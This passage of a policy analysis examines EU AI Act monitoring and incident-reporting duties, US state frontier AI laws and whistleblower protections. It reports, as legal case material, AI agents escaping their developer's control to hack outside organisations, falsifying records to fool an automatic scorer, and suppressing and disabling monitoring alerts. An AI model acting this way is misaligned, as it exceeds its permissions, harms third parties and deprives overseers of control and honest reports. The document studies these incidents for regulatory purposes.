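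Removing the oversight requirement would not by itself remove flawed algorithms either, and some of them would then operate with no human check. Green's proposal avoids this problem by adding a test before adoption, which lawmakers could introduce while keeping Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's own researchers have moved closer to his view. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the hiring and lending experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Green's test would have required a public employer that wanted to use the generic adviser to run a similar experiment first, and results like these would have given it no grounds to claim that its recruiters would correct the bias.

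## European Union duties to monitor and report

Besides its rules on human oversight, the EU AI Act requires certain companies to keep monitoring their AI after release, report serious harm and revise their risk assessments. The Act sets out these duties in two separate regimes.

The AI Act has one regime for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, which it defines mainly by their use. It has another for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable of the models that companies use to build chatbots and agents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As of December 2026, only the regime for models has any practical effect, because lawmakers have postponed the one for high-risk systems.

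### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect data on the system's performance after release and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements for Article 6(1) "high-risk AI systems"*. Such a provider could not wait for an outside study, like the one at Michigan, to find that its system was less accurate than claimed.

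The provider must base this work on a written monitoring plan. The original Act told the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to draw up a compulsory template for the plan. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let companies fit the monitoring to their own organisation. But two makers of recruitment software could then measure bias differently, and a regulator would struggle to compare their results.

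### Serious incidents under Article 73

The Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
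- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not count as a serious incident, but an incident can be serious even if nobody is injured. If an employer used the Joint Research Centre's biased adviser and its managers turned women away as a result, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices product safety) in the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly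 a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

A provider therefore can't extend its deadline by continuing to investigate, as OpenAI in effect did after the Medicare break-in. If it needs more time, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

After reporting, the provider must promptly investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A provider can still repair its system quickly and preserve the evidence if it keeps the old data, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt Artifactory.

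The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to a model whatever people use it for. Foo's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the provider's duties: evaluate the model, try to make it fail through adversarial testing, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

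The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the law. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

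Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company evaluates its model, judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable and explains its reasoning in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. After release, the company continues to assess the risks, using new tests and evidence from real use. It must update the report if a serious incident or anything else undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months. These reports partly address Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed its decision, because the AI Office can examine the reasoning, though the public may see only a summary.

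*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the Code's reporting deadlines. They resemble those in Article 73 but add a category for cybersecurity and a schedule for later reports.

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
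| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's files | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | A complete report after an incomplete one, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until the company resolves the incident |
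| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Who receives the reports | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office if it supervises the system | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The initial deadlines are upper limits, counted from when the company becomes aware. They apply to reports to regulators, so if an AI agent broke into a government website in Europe, they would not ensure that the agency running the website got a prompt warning.

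### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 affects many more companies because it does not depend on high-risk use or systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to disclose that their chatbots are automated and label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

Providers build the notices and marks into their products, while deployers inform the people affected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop that must put up a clear notice because it uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them. These duties help to prevent deception but do little to prevent other harm, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot that has disclosed it is a machine.

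### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. Lawmakers postponed those rules because technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: providers of general-purpose models became subject to their duties.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, and Article 50 took effect.
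- 2 December 2026: providers whose content generators were on the market before August must add machine-readable marks. Bans also begin on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
- 2 December 2027: the rules begin for standalone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.
- 2 August 2028: the rules begin for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

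Articles 72 and 73 do not yet bind anyone, even though they are not in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that they became applicable to some systems on 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to member states while the law was still a proposal, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply, so nobody is subject to the duties. The adopted law postpones the same sections as the proposal, so this reasoning still holds.

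Even after 2027 the rules will not cover every system. A provider that lawfully puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties, unless it changes the design significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Articles 72 and 73 for years, and its provider would have a reason not to improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design is unchanged.

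The guidance on incident reports, which the Act required the Commission to issue by 2 August 2025, is also unfinished. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page has a draft and a reporting template dated 26 September, open for comment until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

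### A hypothetical chatbot incident

Suppose a company has signed the Code and runs a chatbot on its own model, which has systemic risk. On 1 December 2026 a hospital in Lyon tells the company that a patient is in intensive care after following the chatbot's advice on what dose of a heart drug to take. This is serious harm to health, so the company has until 16 December to report it.

The patient dies on 4 December, and the company learns of it the same day. The reporting limit is now ten days, so the deadline is 11 December if the company counts from the hospital's message and 14 December if it counts from the death. The company uses the earlier date. In its first report, it describes the conversation, says the advice probably contributed to the death and lists what staff have yet to check. Meanwhile, it stops the chatbot from answering questions about doses and saves a copy of the faulty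 version.

Investigators look for similar cases in a random sample of 20,000 real conversations about doses and find four dangerous errors, or two in 10,000. At 50,000 such conversations a day, that is about ten dangerous answers daily. The company had tested the model on 5,000 dose questions before release and found no dangerous errors. With a true rate of two in 10,000, a test of that size would find none about 37% of the time, so the testers may have done nothing wrong.

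The company sends an update by 8 January. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures or impose a fine. Article 73 sets a seven-day limit for authorities, but the Act sets no equivalent limit for the Office, so the company should not wait for instructions.

Ten dangerous answers a day could threaten public health, so the company reopens its risk assessment, even though one death does not by itself make this a systemic risk. It adds a check of every dose against an official drug database and tests the new version on questions worded as real users ask them. The company would need about 150,000 representative trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one dangerous answer a day. In the revised model report, it gives both the old test result and the rate found in real use, and commits to sampling conversations every week. If the company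 resolves the incident on 20 January, its final report is due by 21 March.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

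Mondaq dates the AI Office's requests for information to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so he may have seen the letters. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model. No fine or formal finding of a breach appears to have followed so far.

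Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

### Overlapping reports and vague causes

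Companies object that one failure can trigger reports under several laws. Article 73 limits this overlap in two situations. The maker of an AI sepsis alarm that is a medical device, for example, reports under Article 73 only when the incident breached fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. The same limit applies to standalone high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Companies and regulators may still disagree about which duties are equivalent.

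The Omnibus also simplifies reporting for most companies that build a high-risk system on their own model. They will report to the AI Office instead of to a national authority in each country affected. The Office must then inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If a company represented in Ireland harms someone in Poland, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but this rule does not require it to inform the Polish one.

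The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) explains how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws. It is also meant to align EU reports with the common framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The reporting template still needs attention, and Act legal would expect it to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

The objection about causation is harder to answer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized the definition for leaving key terms undefined or vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, also finds the threshold for seriousness vague and questions how authorities could assess it uniformly. Suppose a chatbot tells a banned user how to avoid being flagged again, as ChatGPT reportedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Reasonable people could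 disagree about whether that advice "indirectly" led to killings months later.

The wording also leaves the start of the deadlines open to dispute. By definition, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore argue that the 15 days began only once it had established the cause, because it was not aware of a serious incident before then. The rule on deaths leaves less room for this argument, because the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

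"Reasonable likelihood" is a sensible middle course. If providers had to prove causation before reporting, they could delay for months. If any connection were enough, they would have to report far too much, since ChatGPT has so many users that thousands of them probably die every day from unrelated causes. Companies still need worked examples to apply the test consistently. The Commission's draft offers practical examples for high-risk systems, but providers of general-purpose models can't assume these apply to them, because Article 55 has a separate reporting duty.

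### Confidential reports

An incident report may contain medical details, trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Companies may be less candid if they expect their reports to leak. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows the Office to use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the Act, and protects business secrets when the Office discloses its files. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, with the company's name and any penalty.

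Most incidents will probably never lead to such a decision, so outsiders may learn little about them. Researchers would then be unable to see that several companies had reported the same fault. Publishing regular summaries without names or technical details would reduce this problem at little risk to the companies.

The Office also has a complaint tool, but users must identify themselves and cannot use it to complain about a provider's compliance with its duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for such complaints. Insiders can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

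### Limited capacity to enforce the Act

By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, although the deadline was August 2025. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin in practice only when a country has set up its authority. The postponement of the first high-risk duties to December 2027 gives the late countries more time, but they already have to enforce Article 50 for many systems.

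The Commission argues that central supervision needs fewer people than supervision by member states. In *Omnibus VII*, it estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 more full-time staff to supervise AI systems, including 15 redeployed from other work, while member states would need 117. The final law requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

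The Hugging Face intrusion raised doubts about whether the Office would hear of incidents in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But OpenAI announced its role a day after it identified its agents as the probable attackers, which was within a five-day deadline counted from that identification. OpenAI could have reported earlier only if it had understood its own warnings in May and June.

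Soares quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers firmly, wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models before a major incident occurs. The August requests are encouraging because they covered monitoring and independent evaluation and did not depend on a report of harm. However, when a national authority suspects that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will act.

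## State laws on frontier AI in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act, but three states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

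The three laws require companies to publish how they manage severe risks, follow their own published policies and report certain incidents to the state. None of them sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

### How the three laws compare

Each law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

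The comparison below uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, before final passage.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
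| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
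| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

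As first written, New York's law was much tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

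The remaining penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but these penalties apply only to large ones. A start-up with billions of dollars in funding but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and hide an incident without risking a fine under these provisions.

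The laws' strongest feature may be that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Until 2026, a company that abandoned a promise in its safety policy mainly risked criticism. A company can still change its policy, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The drawback of the fines is that a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine than one that makes vague ones. New York's wording discourages vagueness a little, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

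### What a transparency report contains

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must include:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card. The leading companies probably had to change little. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 partly because the law would formalise what these companies already did.

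"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
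- evading the control of its developer or user

A company could therefore publish a complete report on an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o without mentioning sycophancy.

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith.

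These rules only partly address Mowshowitz's complaint about undisclosed thresholds. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, and the report must summarise the results, but a summary can leave out the number at which the decision would have changed. The company can also remove that number from the framework if it considers the number useful to attackers.

The transparency report is also tied to release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never available to customers, so OpenAI didn't have to publish a report for it. For models used internally, the laws rely on large developers sending the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the developer needs the state office's agreement.

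### The audit in Illinois

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, originally contained a similar provision, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and California's current law, thinks audits could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

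Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

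This is a firmer basis than METR's investigators had, since they depended on OpenAI's goodwill. But the auditor has a different task, which is to check whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, and whether its internal controls are adequate. A company could get a good report by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit would be most useful where a company's practice falls short of its policy, for instance if it promised to monitor every risky evaluation and then ran some without a monitor.

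### Was the July intrusion a critical safety incident?

The duty to report applies to a "critical safety incident", which California defines in four ways. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Type of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Theft, alteration or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
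| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the damage was too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Whether anyone dies or is injured matters most for the reporting of loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, which is a clear loss of control. If they had used the same methods against a hospital, and a patient had died because doctors lost access to the records, OpenAI would have had to report the incident. Its engineers would have had the same faults to fix in both cases, but whether the state learns about those faults depends partly on which computers the agents attack.

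The provision on catastrophic risk is closer to applying than it first appears. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, and both are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. Stolen code could count towards the damage because property includes intangible property, but Hugging Face's losses were almost certainly far below $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the catastrophe happens, though a lawyer could argue that any harm from this kind of conduct is enough because the attack showed that a catastrophic risk was real.

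Deception is the most promising ground for a report because it requires no injury. METR found that some agents had falsified records while looking for ways to deceive OpenAI's automatic scorer. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exemption probably would not apply. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that its agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, not by deceiving anyone. The state would also have to show that the deception itself demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

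A later discovery may fit better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exemption for evaluations would be less likely to apply because the agents were in use. It would still matter whether they had deceived anyone or had permission to change the settings.

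If the July intrusion qualified, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to report it. Counting from 20 July, when the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible, the deadline was 4 August. Under New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date, so the difference would hardly have mattered.

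An earlier start to the deadline would have mattered much more. New York's deadline can begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew about the agents' message board and the agents' route into other parts of the network. If those facts had met the definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. They probably did not meet it, because nothing had yet happened outside OpenAI's network and the agents' use of the board was not clearly deceptive.

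California exempts these reports from its Public Records Act, so outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

The definition also leaves out harms unrelated to rogue agents. If ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge shooter, as Mother Jones reported, that would not be a critical safety incident either, because the eight deaths fall below the threshold of 50 and a chatbot that answers a user's questions has not escaped anyone's control. Under the EU's definition, one death can be enough if an AI system led to it.

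Lowering the reporting threshold to cover serious losses of control would not give the office more reports than it could read carefully. If five developers each reported 80 cases a year, the office would receive about eight a week, which a small staff could read. Lawmakers did have a reason to set a high threshold, since an office that receives reports of every odd output will stop reading them carefully.

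### OpenAI's proposal to extend the law

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It used the term "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

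The Hugging Face attack easily fits that description, which doesn't require anyone to be injured. The Medicare break-in probably fits too, because the agent read internal program files. The proposal would also have required monitoring where OpenAI lacked it in July.

However, if California adopted OpenAI's wording but left the state's definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, a company would have to look for such attacks but could lawfully withhold what it found from the state. To require reporting as well, lawmakers would also need to change that definition.

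The proposal reversed OpenAI's earlier position. In 2025 the company had warned that state lawmakers risked creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which critics blame for many lawsuits over new housing. Whatever the proposal's merits, OpenAI now has a commercial reason to support it, because the company has committed to this kind of monitoring and a law would make its competitors pay for it too.

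SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who must obey the law. The department must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it has no duty to review what counts as an incident.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that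 harms a community or a considerable number of people.

News reports of the suit do not name SB 53 as a ground. A breach of SB 53 could still support an unfair-competition claim, because California courts allow such claims to rest on violations of other laws. OpenAI's alleged assurances about strict controls and constant oversight might violate the statute's ban on misleading statements if they concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its own framework.

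The state may prefer the older law because of its remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine but not for an order to change how a company works. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The penalties could be modest by comparison, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the total could be much larger if it counted misleading statements separately.

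The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's staff that agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described it as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that uploads a harmless file without permission might count as out of control, so it is hard to tell from the total how many were dangerous.

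OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations gives this some support. But Pusateri's reply is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because that claim depends on what OpenAI itself said and did.

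The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from CyberScoop, describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The complaint cites the Medicare portal incident, but OpenAI seems to be right about severity, because the agent in that case worked alone and took little of value. The state has a better point about frequency, since a company that loses control of its agents dozens of times may eventually do so somewhere more dangerous.

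No court has ruled on these claims. The state's most testable claim is that OpenAI gave false assurances, because a judge can compare its statements with its records. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June support him. So do OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it had made for nearly a decade, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports from the complaint. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove because the harm so far has fallen on a limited number of organisations, so the state has to rely largely on possible future harm to hospitals, power grids and the public.

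The case could be valuable even if California loses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Emails or testimony could show why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a question METR did not investigate. If the parties settle early, the public may never see that evidence.

### Attempts to override state law

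The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and rejected it in July. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, a provision in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*).

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that seeks to limit state AI laws through Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

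In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). They oppose federal override but support federal rules that leave their own powers intact.

The practical argument for a single national rule is that companies release the same model in every state. With 50 state laws, they might face 50 sets of definitions, forms and deadlines, and officials in one state could miss a pattern that was obvious from reports sent to another. The democratic argument is that California's rules affect how companies build models for the whole country, although people in other states can't vote there.

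So far the burden of complying with several states' laws is light. A company that sends the same report to all three states within 72 hours will meet every ordinary deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a common template. The argument about the burden would become much stronger if other states adopted conflicting rules. Companies opposed SB 53 because they feared it would lead to such conflicts.

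Critics of that law also doubted that paperwork makes anyone safer. Albergotti cites an analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who argued that the law punishes missing documents rather than harm. That is a largely fair description of the penalties, but a law that punished only harm would not apply to a company that lost control of its agents and, by chance, caused no harm.

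The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a substitute. Wiener calls it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. The Daily Herald reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that structured transparency can build the evidence for later regulation. Other states and Congress can decide whether to require audits based on whether the Illinois audits uncover problems that published reports missed or only produce paperwork.

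The states are testing a rather limited range of approaches, however. Their laws differ on deadlines, audits and registration, but all three define a critical safety incident the same way, so an attack like the one in July could go unreported in all three states. Congress would learn more from a state that required reports of serious near misses than from another state that adopted the same definition.

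To avoid duplicate reports, all three laws already let the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would require equivalent audits. California and Illinois also prevent cities from adopting their own rules on frontier AI, which keeps requirements uniform within each state.

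A federal law on these terms would give companies most of the simplicity they want without reducing what they must report. Overriding the state laws before such a law exists would leave the public with less information about severe risks and would again let companies change their safety policies without giving a reason.

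## Employees who report safety concerns

California, New York and Illinois require companies to report incidents, but a company will do so only after it notices an incident and accepts that it meets the definition. Employees may know about a danger long before that. Whether they speak up depends largely on what they could lose by doing so, and OpenAI has been in public disputes about this since 2024.

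### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company can't fire former employees, so without such an agreement it has much less power to keep them quiet.

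That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to block warnings. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

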